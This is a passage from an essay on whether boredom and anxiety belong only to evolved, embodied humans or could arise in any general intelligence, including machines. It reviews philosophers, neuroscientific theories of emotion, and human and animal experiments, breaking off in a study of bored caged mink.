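Heidegger denied that animals can be bored. He called the stone "worldless", the animal "poor in world" and the human being "world-forming". As Kuperus (2007) explains in *Attunement, Deprivation, and Drive*, Heidegger thought an animal responds to things without grasping them *as* the things they are. A bee flies to a blossom but doesn't know it as a blossom. Drives carry the animal from one thing to the next, a condition Heidegger calls captivation. It can never stand back from its activity and find it empty, so it has no moods at all, including boredom.

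Heidegger's main example is an experiment in which a biologist cut away a bee's abdomen while it was sucking honey. The bee went on sucking while the honey ran out behind it. Heidegger concluded that the bee could not recognise that there was too much honey.

The experiment is weak evidence for this. An intact bee stops eating when it is full, and the operation may have removed the signal of fullness. Continuing to eat also doesn't show that the bee fails to recognise food. A person with Prader-Willi syndrome, a genetic condition that causes constant hunger, may keep eating while knowing that they have had too much. Even if Heidegger was right about bees, he would need separate evidence about dogs and chimpanzees.

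The contrast between humans and animals is also less sharp than it looks. Heidegger thought that people lose themselves in everyday tasks and appointments, and Kuperus points out that this resembles the captivation of animals. Heidegger distinguishes the two by saying that daily life holds people captive, which implies that they could escape, for instance through profound boredom, whereas an animal is simply absorbed in what it does. Kuperus still finds the distinction between human action and animal behaviour "quite indeterminate".

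Profound boredom may not be a kind of boredom. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boredom* reports that the classicist Peter Toohey regards it as a form of depression, and that philosophers in the analytic tradition tend to agree. Oliver-Skuse, in *Itchy Feet*, accepts both profound, or existential, boredom and the everyday kind. In existential boredom everything looks uninteresting, whereas in everyday boredom one thing looks dull because others look better, as when someone in a staff meeting keeps glancing at a sunny patch of grass. An animal that could never doubt the point of its existence might still feel everyday boredom.

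Arthur Schopenhauer thought that animals feel very little boredom, and that among people it increases with intelligence because the world is seldom rich enough to hold a genius's interest. If the same were true of machines, the most intelligent ones would be the most bored. Henry David Thoreau thought nearly the opposite, that an alert mind always finds something fascinating, even in the hum of a mosquito. Neither tested his claim, but both seem coherent, and if Thoreau was right, a very intelligent agent might never be bored.

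### LeDoux on defence and feeling

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux spent decades studying how rats learn to freeze when they hear a tone that predicts a shock. This learning depends on the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain often called the fear centre. LeDoux came to think that name was misleading. He argues that circuits involving the amygdala detect threats and organise defences, and that any animal needs some mechanism to do this if it is to survive. The conscious feelings of fear and anxiety, in his view, depend on further activity, mainly in the cortex.

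In *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness* (2017), LeDoux and the philosopher Richard Brown propose that a person feels fear when the brain forms a representation of its own lower-level states. That representation draws on memories of similar situations and includes the self as the one in danger. On their account, a threat may make my heart race, but I will not feel afraid unless my brain represents the threat as happening to me.

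Experiments on people support the distinction between defensive responses and feelings of fear. When researchers flash a threatening picture too briefly for viewers to notice, the amygdala can respond even though the viewers report no fear. People with a damaged amygdala can also feel fear. In 2013, Justin Feinstein and colleagues asked three patients with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain to inhale air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which produces a sense of suffocation. All three panicked, including a woman known to researchers for showing no fear of snakes or haunted houses. LeDoux also thinks the distinction may explain why drugs that make rats bolder often help anxious patients less than hoped, since a drug could change behaviour without much changing the feeling.

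These results make it doubtful that amygdala activity is the feeling of fear, but they don't show that the feeling requires a representation of oneself. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp believed that basic feelings arise in older brain regions beneath the cortex that all mammals share. He could point to patients who report terror when surgeons stimulate a region of the midbrain. LeDoux can reply that these patients also have a cortex to interpret the stimulation. It is difficult to settle the disagreement by asking people what they feel, because anyone able to answer has both a midbrain and a cortex.

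LeDoux thinks scientists have no good way to establish that animals have feelings, and that behaviour is not enough to show it. He doesn't claim that animals definitely lack them. His theory does not sharply separate humans from other animals, because the capacity to represent oneself may come in degrees and other apes may have some of it.

A machine might also have a self-representation. Sloman's architecture includes a layer that monitors the agent's own thinking, and Wang's NARS includes a representation of itself. If the right kind of self-representation were enough for feeling, such a system could in principle be anxious in LeDoux's sense. But a program can store the sentence "I am in danger" without feeling anything, as far as anyone can tell. To extend the theory to machines, a defender would have to explain what makes a self-representation conscious and then show that a computer can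 have one of that kind.

### Emotion without feeling

The philosopher Anand Vaidya thinks this demand is often misplaced. In *Can machines have emotions?* (2024), he criticises what he calls the naïve argument, that machines cannot have emotions because emotions require feelings and machines cannot feel. He rejects the premise that emotions require feelings.

Vaidya uses anger as an example. Suppose a colleague has seriously wronged a woman, and she uses breathing exercises and meditation to slow her heart and calm the feeling. She still judges that the colleague wronged her, and she may act on that judgement next week. Vaidya says that she is still angry. If so, the judgement was essential to her anger, but the feeling and the bodily agitation were not.

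Vaidya then argues that a machine could make such a judgement. He uses a common distinction between *phenomenal consciousness*, which is what an experience is like for someone, and *access consciousness*, which is having information available for reasoning and action. A self-driving car can represent a pedestrian and stop without having any experience of seeing one. He thinks a machine with general intelligence would have access consciousness, so it could judge that someone had harmed it deliberately and seriously, and could therefore be angry without feeling anything.

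An obvious reply is that the woman is no longer angry and only has a grievance. Vaidya discusses a version of this objection in which every change in feeling produces a new type of anger. He answers that there would then be absurdly many types, including a new one for each small drop in heart rate. This is a good answer to that version, but not to the weaker claim that anger requires *some* feeling. He maintains that a well-trained person could reduce the feeling to nothing and still be angry, but this is what his opponent denies.

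Vaidya limits his claim to certain emotions and says that rage, sympathy and compassion do depend on feeling. Anxiety seems to belong with them, as one of his own cases suggests. A person standing on a bridge she knows is safe may still be terrified of falling. Vaidya says she could have the feelings that usually accompany fear without having the emotion, because she judges that there is nothing to fear. By the same reasoning, a patient who panics on every flight but fully accepts that flying is safe would not be anxious, though most clinicians would consider this an obvious case of anxiety.

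Boredom is just as hard to reduce to a judgement. The accountant can be bored by a ledger she considers vital, and can happily watch a television programme she considers worthless, so the natural candidate, "this isn't worth my time", doesn't fit.

Vaidya gives a reason not to conclude from a machine's lack of feelings alone that it has no emotions, but his own theory doesn't cover boredom or anxiety. Sloman's account explains anxiety better because it depends on control of attention rather than judgement. The patient on the plane cannot stop thinking about a crash, whatever she believes, and a machine could have the same trouble. Both accounts support the claim that a machine could have emotions, but not that every intelligent machine would.

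### Barrett on learned concepts

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett agrees with LeDoux that people are not born with a circuit that produces the feeling of fear, but she gives culture a much larger role. In *How Emotions Are Made* (2017), she argues that the brain constantly predicts what the body will need and what sensations will follow. These sensations give rise to *affect*, a general sense of being comfortable or uncomfortable, calm or agitated. The brain makes sense of affect using concepts it has learned, largely from other people.

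If an accountant's stomach tightens just before lunch, her brain may treat the sensation as hunger, but after a missed call from a relative's care home, it may treat the same sensation as anxiety. Barrett argues that applying the concept of anxiety turns the sensation into anxiety and prepares her to act, rather than naming anxiety that was already there.

Researchers have repeatedly looked for a bodily pattern or brain region unique to one emotion, and Barrett takes their mixed results as evidence for her theory. She also cites a 2014 study in which Kristen Lindquist, Barrett and colleagues asked three patients with semantic dementia, a disease that destroys knowledge of what words and things mean, to sort photographs of faces by emotion. Healthy people make piles such as anger, fear and sadness, but the patients mostly separated pleasant, unpleasant and neutral faces. This suggests that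 people use concepts to recognise emotions in others, but it doesn't establish that someone who had lost the concept of fear would no longer feel afraid.

In Barrett's theory, a baby or a rat can feel unpleasantly agitated but does not have anxiety as an adult human does. Her argument comes closer than most to singling out humans, because no other species is known to teach its young emotion concepts. A machine could perhaps learn these concepts from people, but without a body to regulate, it would have no sensations to apply them to.

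A defender of the general-intelligence view could answer that by anxiety they just mean unpleasant agitation combined with a search for danger. To that extent, the disagreement is about what the word "anxiety" means. But Barrett's theory also implies that people with different concepts should have different emotions, and researchers can investigate whether they do.

### What emotion words show

In *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (2019), Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues compared words for 24 emotion concepts in 2,474 languages from 20 language families. They looked for words that cover two concepts, assuming that speakers tend to see such concepts as similar. For example, one word covers grief and regret in Persian, and one covers grief and anxiety in a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus.

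The patterns varied widely between families. Anxiety was closely related to fear in the Tai-Kadai languages of Southeast Asia and southern China, but closer to grief and regret in Austroasiatic languages, a family that includes Vietnamese and Khmer. Families that were geographically close tended to have more similar patterns. But languages everywhere tended to separate pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, and agitated emotions from calm ones.

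This fits Barrett's theory quite well, including her view that affect is universal but specific emotions are not. But the study compared vocabularies, and people can distinguish things their language calls by the same word. Russian speakers, for example, use one word for both hand and arm but know the difference. Researchers would have to study the speakers as well as their words to show that Tai-Kadai and Austroasiatic speakers *feel* anxiety differently.

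A comparison of human languages also cannot show that anything is unique to humans. If anxiety varied as much as the words for it do, it would be hard to call it one human faculty, let alone a feature of every intelligence. The structure these languages share consists of distinctions that a rat might also make.

### Was anyone bored before "boredom"?

English speakers began to complain of being "bored" in the 1760s, and the noun "boredom" followed in the nineteenth century. Dictionaries often cite Charles Dickens's *Bleak House* (early 1850s) for the noun, although a few writers used it earlier. Some scholars conclude from this that boredom itself is modern.

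When boredom first arose matters to the general-intelligence view. The ancient Romans were presumably as intelligent as people are now, and had as little time and knowledge. If they were never bored, that would be enough to show, without evidence from machines, that not every generally intelligent agent gets bored.

People before modern times probably were bored, though. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even scholars who consider boredom modern generally admit that it had precursors. In the first century, the Roman philosopher Seneca described people who yawn and loll about, or travel restlessly, asking how long they must endure the same things. Medieval Christians wrote of *acedia*, which afflicted monks and hermits, and sometimes blamed it on a "noonday demon". Evagrius, a fourth-century monk, wrote that the sun hardly seems to move for a monk with acedia, who keeps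 looking out of the window and comes to hate his cell and to imagine living somewhere else. Dragging time, wandering attention and a desire to escape are also the main signs of boredom today.

Acedia also had a moral meaning that boredom has mostly lost. It suggested that something was wrong with the monk's soul, whereas a bored accountant can blame the work. Acedia and boredom therefore differ if guilt is part of the state, but Evagrius knew boredom well if it is defined as whatever drives people out of unsatisfying activities.

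The late appearance of the word "boredom" in English doesn't show when people began to feel bored. People breathed oxygen long before chemists named it in the 1770s. Barrett could object that emotions, unlike oxygen, depend on concepts. But she doesn't think every concept needs its own word, and the monks had both a concept and a word. The French also used *ennui* long before the English used "boredom". The historical evidence suggests that culture affects what people find boring and what they think being bored implies about them, but it gives little reason to believe that any culture has been free of boredom.

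### Programs fitted to the past

Evolution might explain why emotions are so widespread among people even if they are not features of intelligence. The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby describe an emotion as a program that coordinates the mind's other programs. They imagine someone walking alone at night who suspects that a stranger is following. The walker's hearing sharpens, hunger disappears, and the heart prepares the body to run. The walker looks for places to hide or people to call, and forgets about tomorrow's plans. Without this coordination, the programs could interfere with one another, and an animal might fall asleep while a predator was chasing it.

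Tooby and Cosmides argue that natural selection built this coordination because such situations occurred repeatedly over many generations. A person doesn't have to learn from experience what stalkers do. The program contains a response that worked well on average in the past, even when it suits the present badly. This would explain why people learn to fear snakes more readily than electrical sockets. Yudkowsky's claim that people value novelty for its own sake relies on similar reasoning about evolved traits.

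This argument supports the evolved-animal view because it ties emotions to evolutionary history. Humans have emotions that reflect the problems their ancestors faced, and other animals have emotions that reflect the problems of their own ancestors. A computer, however intelligent, has no ancestors that escaped from predators.

Similar problems can, however, lead to similar solutions by different routes. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes that form an image with a lens, and engineers build cameras that do the same. An artificial agent with many subsystems would also need to coordinate them. For example, a robot under attack should not begin its weekly maintenance. A designer could write a program to handle this, or training could produce one by favouring versions of the agent that did well. The result might have the same function as fear, but with different triggers and a different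 mechanism.

The evolutionary argument is therefore persuasive about the details of human anxiety, such as a pounding heart or a fear of snakes, but less so as a claim that nothing else could have a state with the same function. It does show that such a state would need an origin, and that intelligence alone doesn't supply the triggers.

### Feeling as regulation of a living body

Antonio Damasio argues that feeling depends on having a body to keep alive, which a computer lacks. He uses "emotion" for a set of automatic changes in the body and "feeling" for the mind's experience of them. William James had proposed in 1884 that people first tremble and then feel afraid, because the feeling is the perception of the trembling. Damasio adds that feelings have a biological purpose. An organism has to keep its temperature, blood sugar and much else within narrow limits, and it learns from its feelings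 how well it is doing so.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth takes a related view in *Being You* (2021). He argues that the brain predicts the state of the body to control it, and that emotions are how we experience these predictions. He doubts that computers will become conscious just by becoming more intelligent, because consciousness may depend on being alive.

People with severe spinal cord injuries are a test of such theories. They receive much less feedback from their bodies, yet many still report strong emotions, including fear. Damasio answers that some signals still reach the brain through the blood and through nerves that bypass the spinal cord, and that the brain can also simulate a bodily state that isn't occurring. The second answer weakens the theory somewhat, because it lets a feeling occur without the bodily change. Damasio can still say that the brain learned to simulate such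 states from a body it had to regulate.

Vaidya warns against confusing the cause of an emotion with what makes it that emotion. Adrenaline, for example, may produce anger in people without being essential to it. The warning is sound, but Damasio and Seth treat the body as more than a cause. They think a feeling is *about* the body, somewhat as a map is about a territory, so a system with nothing to regulate would have nothing to feel.

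This argument applies to mice as much as to humans, and perhaps to insects and even some machines. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Damasio propose robots made of soft, easily damaged materials, with sensors throughout their bodies, that would have to keep themselves in working order. They think such machines might develop something like feelings. Seth is more cautious, because a robot that maintains its battery is very unlike a cell that constantly rebuilds itself. Both positions tighten the condition that an anxious agent must have something to lose, because they require that thing to be its own body.

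### Who would qualify

These arguments do not reinforce one another as much as a defender of the human-faculty view might hope, because they exclude different things.

| Argument | What an agent needs | Who could have the state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kierkegaard | To see its future choices as its own and open, and to care what it becomes | In his view humans only; in principle any agent that represents itself in this way |
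| Heidegger | To grasp things as what they are, and to find its own existence an issue | In his view humans only; in principle any agent with these capacities |
| LeDoux | A conscious representation of itself as in danger | Humans, perhaps other apes, possibly a machine |
| Barrett | Bodily sensations and learned emotion concepts | Humans, and perhaps a machine with a body and a human upbringing |
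| Tooby and Cosmides | A history of natural selection | Humans and other animals |
| Damasio and Seth | A living body to regulate | Humans and other animals; for Damasio, possibly a vulnerable robot |

The arguments from evolution and from the body provide little reason to restrict anxiety to humans. Anyone who relies on Kierkegaard or LeDoux instead can exclude most animals, but has to explain why a machine that represented itself well enough would not be capable of anxiety. Requiring both a living body and a reflective self would leave only humans and perhaps a few other animals, but the arguments for both requirements would have to succeed.

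All six also allow a general intelligence that is never bored or anxious, provided that it can lack the item in the middle column. It is easiest to imagine one lacking a body or an evolutionary past. The hardest item to imagine it lacking is a representation of itself, which an agent would need in order to plan around its own limits. If anything on the list comes with general intelligence, it is probably self-representation, although planning around one's limits requires much less than Kierkegaard's concern about who one will become does.

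### Why feeling matters morally

Most people think it wrong to frighten a dog for fun because of what the fright is like for the dog. A smoke detector performs part of fear's function by detecting danger, but setting it off does not wrong it. Moral concern about suffering therefore depends mainly on whether a being has the same feelings we do. A similar mechanism matters as evidence, since a brain like ours makes feelings like ours more likely. Some philosophers hold that an agent with goals could have interests that deserve respect even if it felt nothing, but frustrating those interests would not make it suffer. Vaidya's unfeeling machine, for example, might have a justified grievance against its owner without ever having felt distress.

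## Experiments on people

People can report how bored or anxious they feel, so psychologists can vary a quantity from the formal models, such as how much a person can still learn from a task, and see whether the reports change with it. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that other intelligent agents have boredom and anxiety, because every participant has a human body, a human upbringing and the same evolutionary history, which are essential according to the rival views. A mismatch could weaken the general-intelligence view more than a match would strengthen it. If human boredom does not follow the value of information, there is less reason to think that a program that calculates this value shares our boredom.

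### Boredom and what is left to learn

Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, used a guessing game to test whether people get bored when they have nothing useful to learn. Twenty-five Princeton students tried to predict the next number a virtual machine would show, from 0 to 100, and earned more points for closer guesses. In some games the numbers clustered around a fixed average, which players could learn. In others the machine showed players each number before they guessed, so they had nothing to learn. In the rest every number was equally likely, so there was no pattern to find. Each game lasted 30 rounds, and players regularly rated their boredom on a slider.

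People were most bored by the games with displayed answers, followed by the random games and then the learnable ones. Boredom rose over time in all of them. Geana and colleagues then grouped games by how much the players' predictions had improved, and averaged the boredom ratings in each group. Improvement accounted for about a quarter of the variation in boredom, though averaging tends to make a relationship look stronger than it is from game to game.

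These results support a link between boredom and learning, but Agrawal's model has trouble explaining the random games. Neither the random games nor the displayed-answer games have anything to teach, and copying a displayed answer guarantees full points, while guessing a random number usually earns fewer. The model therefore predicts that the displayed-answer games should be less boring. Players found them more boring, which suggests that an impossible task can be less boring than a trivial one. One possible defense of the model is that players need several rounds to discover that a game is random, and until then it seems worth learning. But the result is easier to explain if people need a certain amount of mental engagement, as Trudel and colleagues suggest, since guessing a number takes more thought than copying one off the screen.

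In a second experiment, players could end any game at any time and start another. (The paper gives 20 participants, though its statistics imply 24.) Nobody stayed for all 100 rounds of any game, but players stayed longest in the learnable ones. They quit early in the games that displayed the answer, even though those games offered the easiest points and players' pay depended partly on performance.

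Geana and colleagues offer two explanations. Players might have learned to recognise the random games sooner by trying more games, which would have earned them points later in the session. Or people may have a general bias towards exploring, from evolution or experience, because there is usually more to learn in the real world than in a laboratory game. If the second explanation is right, boredom is partly a rule of thumb. Players didn't rate their boredom in this experiment, so the link between boredom and quitting depends on ratings from the first experiment.

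A third experiment tested the effect of opportunity cost. Forty students played a gambling game for about 20 minutes, knowing what they would do afterwards. Ten expected to watch an educational video that others had rated as very interesting, ten expected to count the words in a two-page article on mathematical typography, and the rest expected something moderately interesting. The students expecting the video found the gambling game more boring than those expecting the word count. The groups were small, but the difference is in the direction that Kurzban's theory predicts.

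But the students couldn't swap the gambling game for the video, and nothing they learned by exploring in the game would help them with the video. Geana and colleagues suggest that people form one overall estimate of how good their alternatives are and apply it even to choices where it is irrelevant, which an ideal decision maker would not do.

The gambling game also varied the number of free choices, giving players one in some rounds and six in others. They tried the less familiar option more often when they had six, for the same reason that the fishing agent should explore while it has many days left. The more bored they were, the more they explored, but only in the six-choice rounds. Boredom may have made them curious about the other option. But part of the increase came from less consistent choices, which may simply have been careless.

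### Bored with nothing better to do

If boredom signals that something else would be a better use of one's time, people with no good alternatives should feel little boredom. *Just think* (Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues, 2014) reports 11 studies that put people in roughly this position. Participants sat alone in a room for 6 to 15 minutes with nothing to do but think. They typically didn't enjoy it, and they enjoyed mundane activities much more.

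In the best-known of these studies, participants could also press a button to give themselves an electric shock. They had already felt the shock and rated how unpleasant it was. According to Scientific American's *Guys Prefer Electric Shocks to Boredom*, two thirds of the men and a quarter of the women pressed the button at least once.

Fox and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, point out that 57% of the participants never pressed the shock button and only 17% pressed it more than twice. Nearly everyone therefore spent nearly all of the 15 minutes thinking. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014), in *Would you fund this movie?*, reply that they too had expected people to enjoy thinking, and were surprised that participants didn't enjoy it much even with time to prepare and a choice of topics. This is a fair answer to the claim that people like being left alone with their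 thoughts, but it doesn't address how rarely participants shocked themselves. Pressing the button once in 15 minutes shows that a person wanted a brief interruption, but it doesn't show that they find thinking worse than pain.

*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* confirmed in later experiments that many people press the button, with between 63% and 89% of participants doing so. The researchers also helped some participants to think pleasant thoughts and others unpleasant ones. The first group enjoyed the experience more, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how they used the shocks. Escape from unpleasant thoughts therefore doesn't seem to be the main motive, which leaves boredom and curiosity as candidates.

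A model that counts only reward and useful information has trouble explaining either the boredom or the shocks. The shock hurts, and someone who has already felt it has little to learn from feeling it again. Pressing the button is like a fishing agent's trip to a beautiful lake it knows is empty, which is some evidence that people value stimulation for itself. The set-point account explains both more easily, because even a painful event might bring a person's engagement back up. Defenders of the information model could answer that outside the laboratory, people learn more from doing almost anything than from sitting still, so a rule that favours action would usually serve them well. That may be true, but it explains a human rule of thumb and gives no reason to expect the same rule in a machine.

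### How boredom differs from other unpleasant states

A person alone in a bare room might be frustrated or miserable as well as bored. In *Boredom Begs to Differ*, van Tilburg and Igou (2016) tested whether people distinguish boredom from ten other states: sadness, anger, frustration, fear, disgust, depression, guilt, shame, regret and disappointment. In the first study, 101 American adults rated how similar each pair of states was. In the second, 136 psychology students watched a clip about Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience and reported how they felt. The clip is disturbing, but some of the students found it boring because their lecturers had shown it so often. In the third, 204 adults said how often they experienced each state.

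Boredom was clearly distinct from the other states in all three studies, especially as a passing feeling. How bored the students were at that moment did not correlate significantly with any of the other ten states. But people who are often bored also tend to have all the other unpleasant feelings more often.

Participants then rated each state on six qualities. They described boredom as only mildly unpleasant, and as low in arousal, challenge, meaning, attention and relevance to morality. Lack of meaning and attention distinguished boredom most from the other states. Low arousal distinguished it less, which is consistent with the earlier evidence that bored people can be either sluggish or agitated.

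These results help describe boredom in a way that would not fit fear equally well. A machine could easily have something like low attention, if it devoted little of its processing to a task. It is harder to say what meaning would be in a machine, because neither Agrawal's equation nor the simplest predictive account includes a term for it. If a meaningless task is just one that serves none of the agent's goals, a machine could recognise it. But if meaning is a connection with one's own past and future, which Heidegger's dinner guest missed, far fewer machines could recognise its absence.

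van Tilburg and Igou asked their participants to rate the emotions themselves and not particular tasks. The ratings therefore reveal what people associate with boredom, but they don't establish that making a task less meaningful makes people more bored.

### Stress and the chance of a shock

Formal models differ on whether anxiety should rise with the likelihood of harm or with uncertainty about it. In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans*, de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) tested which of several kinds of uncertainty matters for stress. On each of 320 trials, the 45 participants saw a picture of one of two rocks and predicted whether a snake was under it. If there was, they received a painful shock on the hand, whatever they had predicted. Correct predictions earned 5 pence each. The chance of a snake ranged from 10% to 90% and changed without warning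 every 26 to 38 trials. Participants rated their stress 65 times, and the researchers also recorded sweating in 37 of them and pupil size in 22.

de Berker and colleagues explain the different kinds of uncertainty with a football season. A lucky bounce can decide a match, nobody yet knows how good a team with new players is, and the manager may leave. Stress was most closely related to uncertainty of the first kind, which comes from chance and remains even when a person knows the odds. If a participant believes that the probability of a shock is p, this uncertainty is

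p × (1 − p)

This measure is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%, and falls to 0.21 at 70% and 0.09 at 90%. If stress follows it, a person who is almost sure of a shock should be less stressed than one who thinks a shock is as likely as not. Consistent with this, at the start of a trial, pupils were widest and skin conductance was highest when participants thought the chance was about even.

The stress ratings are less decisive. Irreducible uncertainty best accounted for stress in an estimated 41% of participants, so many people's stress may have followed something else. None of the four models that de Berker and colleagues compared was based simply on the likelihood of a shock. Participants who were unsure whether a shock was coming were also equally unsure which prediction would earn the 5 pence. They took longest to answer when the odds were even, and some of their stress may have come from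 having to guess. A version of the experiment without predictions could separate the stress of guessing from the stress of not knowing whether a shock was coming.

If the result holds, it fits the entropy account, since entropy also peaks when two outcomes are equally likely. Nesse's smoke-detector model doesn't explain why an alarm would weaken as danger becomes more certain. Nesse could reply that his model concerns defences that work, and nothing these participants did could prevent a shock. Someone who knows a shock is coming can at least brace for it. The experiment also kept the strength of the shock constant, so it didn't test how stress depends on the stakes, which is where the entropy account is weakest.

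People whose stress followed uncertainty more closely also made better predictions, with a correlation of 0.37 for stress ratings and 0.62 for pupil size. de Berker and colleagues take this as a sign that stress helps people learn in dangerous surroundings. That is reasonable, but people who paid closer attention might have both predicted better and reacted more to changes in the odds.

These results concern stress, which is not quite the same as anxiety. Participants filled in a questionnaire about anxiety, but de Berker and colleagues do not report the results. Participants also always had about a second to answer, so the experiment doesn't test Simon's claim that unexpected deadlines create the need for an alarm.

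A more recent study, *Uncertain Drop vs. Socially Evaluated Cold Pressor*, found that an uncertain drop caused stronger bodily and psychological responses than a standard stress test in which people hold a hand in very cold water while someone evaluates them. This is consistent with uncertainty being important, but the two tests differ in so many other ways that the comparison can't isolate the effect of uncertainty.

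### Do anxious people learn differently?

A person's general tendency to be anxious, or *trait anxiety*, might affect how they learn about danger. A simple learner updates its estimate of a danger like this:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the learning rate. Suppose someone thinks a shock is 25% likely and then receives one. A learning rate of 0.1 raises the estimate to 32.5%, and a rate of 0.6 raises it to 70%. *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* explains that a learner should update its estimate slowly when outcomes are noisy but the odds stay fixed, and quickly when the odds keep changing.

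Browning, Behrens and colleagues (2015), in *Anxious individuals have difficulty learning the causal statistics of aversive environments*, tested whether anxious people make this adjustment. Thirty participants repeatedly chose between two shapes, either of which might give them a shock. In one block of 90 trials, the same shape was always more dangerous. In another block of 90, the more dangerous shape switched every 20 trials. Participants generally learned faster in the changeable block, as they should. But the higher their trait anxiety, the less they adjusted their learning rate between the blocks (r = −0.42), and the less their pupils responded to the changeability (r = −0.51). More anxious participants didn't learn significantly faster or slower overall, but they received more shocks on the hardest choices.

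De Berker and colleagues related passing stress to the uncertainty of the moment, whereas Browning and colleagues compared people who differ in how anxious they usually are. Browning and colleagues' result therefore can't show that anxiety follows uncertainty. If anything, it suggests that anxious people are less sensitive to one kind of uncertainty.

With only 30 participants, a correlation of −0.42 is compatible with a true value from about −0.07 to −0.68, so later studies are important. In *Impaired adaptation of learning to contingency volatility in internalizing psychopathology*, Gagne, Zika and colleagues (2020) tested 86 people, 32 of whom had a diagnosis of major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, and another 147 online. They again found that some people adjusted their learning too little in response to volatility, whether the outcomes were shocks or money. But this was associated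 with the symptoms that anxiety and depression share, not with those specific to anxiety.

*Absence of Systematic Effects of Internalizing Psychopathology on Learning Under Uncertainty* describes a larger project, in which eight experiments with a total of 820 people found no consistent relationship between how people learned and their symptoms of anxiety and depression. In one game, players placed a flame where they expected a predator to attack. Those with higher trait anxiety said the game made them more anxious, but they learned about as well as everyone else.

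Reviewers of the project noted that few participants are likely to have been clinically anxious, and that the game most like Browning's measured individual learning rates unreliably. Unreliable measurement can hide a real relationship, but it also makes the earlier positive findings from games of this kind, which came from far fewer people, less trustworthy. In the general population, any link between anxiety and this sort of learning is probably small.

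### Mistaking noise for change

Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, propose instead that anxious people mistake noise for change, so they treat bad luck as a sign that the world has become more dangerous. Someone who does this would learn fast even in stable conditions and have little room to speed up when conditions change. That would explain Browning's result, except that the more anxious participants in that experiment did not learn significantly faster in the stable block. Piray and Daw answer that larger studies do find higher learning rates in anxious people, including a study of 122 people in which the anxious participants were quicker to abandon an option after a loss.

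Recent experiments that vary noise and change separately give this proposal some support. In *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, people who failed to allow for noise had more anxious and depressive symptoms, while those who failed to allow for change scored higher on externalizing, which covers problems such as impulsiveness and aggression. In the first experiment in *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity*, noise led people with more anxious traits to switch more often after a loss, but only when the odds rarely changed, where a failure to allow for noise should be easiest to see.

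Findings about anxiety and learning don't always match predictions or each other. *Trait anxiety selectively amplifies reward learning under uncertainty* tested a publicly registered prediction that anxious people would learn especially fast from punishment. It found instead that they learned faster from reward, in noisy conditions where the odds changed slowly. A recent review, *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, still divides studies into those that find unusual learning rates in anxious people, those that find trouble adjusting these rates, and those that find no relationship.

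Comparisons between anxious and calm people also can't show what causes what. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying fear-biased adaptation learning in changing environments* describes two experiments that varied fear directly. After neutral cues, participants learned faster when conditions changed often, but after fearful cues they did not. Fear may therefore temporarily interfere with this adjustment, even in people who normally have no difficulty with it.

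Most formal models of anxiety don't depend on the outcome of this debate. Gagne and Dayan's worrier and the unlucky animal in the burrow, for example, both learn normally. The results of the flame game fit these models fairly well, since people felt more anxious without learning any worse. But the results don't favour these models over a theory in which anxiety is just a feeling with little effect on learning.

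### Anxiety and exploration

The animal in its burrow illustrates a prediction that anxious agents explore too little. *Expecting the unexpected*, a review of how learning under uncertainty develops with age, mentions reduced exploration as an alternative account of anxiety. But in many experiments, the anxious people who quickly abandon an option after a loss would seem to explore more than others.

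These findings may be compatible, because people can leave an option for different reasons. A player might switch out of curiosity about the other option or out of fear after a bad result, and in a game with only two options, both motives lead to the same choice. An experimenter could tell them apart by adding a third, untried option. A curious player would be drawn to it, while a frightened one would probably prefer whichever familiar option had been safest.

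## Studies of other animals

Other animals can't report boredom or anxiety, so researchers change an animal's circumstances and see how its behaviour changes. They therefore need a definition of emotion that doesn't depend on speech. As *Unexpected appetitive events promote positive affective state in juvenile European sea bass* explains, scientists who equate emotions with feelings, and accept only verbal reports as evidence of feelings, can study emotion only in humans. Many scientists now look instead for features that distinguish emotions from reflexes. An emotion outlasts its cause, varies in strength, is positive or negative, and carries over into new situations. An animal could show all these features without feeling anything, as LeDoux would point out.

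### Testing an animal that cannot speak

The simplest test for boredom is to offer an animal something new and measure how quickly it approaches and how long it stays. For anxiety, researchers often measure how much an animal avoids exposed places. Rats prefer the enclosed arms of a raised maze to the open ones, and stressed rats enter the open arms even less. If a drug that relieves anxiety in people makes stressed rats enter the open arms more, that suggests a similar mechanism in rats and people, unless the drug has only made the rats more active.

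A judgement-bias test measures how an animal interprets an ambiguous signal. *Modelling cognitive affective biases in major depressive disorder using rodents* describes the first such test, in which Harding and colleagues taught rats that one tone predicted a reward and another a punishment, then played tones in between. Rats that had lived under mild stress responded more often as if a punishment were coming, much as a worried person may take a late reply as bad news.

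### Bored mink

A mink lying in a bare cage with its eyes open might be bored, apathetic or depressed. Meagher and Mason (2012), in *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, distinguished between these possibilities by offering mink both pleasant and unpleasant things. A bored animal should take more interest than usual in everything, even things it normally dislikes, because it wants almost any stimulation, while an apathetic animal should take less. An animal that has lost its capacity for pleasure, a common symptom of depression, should lose interest in rewards but respond normally to unpleasant things.

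Meagher and Mason studied 29 mink, about ten months old. For seven months, 16 had lived in plain wire cages. The other 13 had the same kind of cage plus a tunnel to a larger one with running water, shelves and a supply of new toys. The researchers then presented each mink with up to ten things, for five minutes at a time. The unpleasant ones were puffs of air, an eagle's silhouette, a handling glove and bobcat urine. The neutral ones included a maraca and a scented candle, and the pleasant ones included a moving toothbrush, which mink like to chase.

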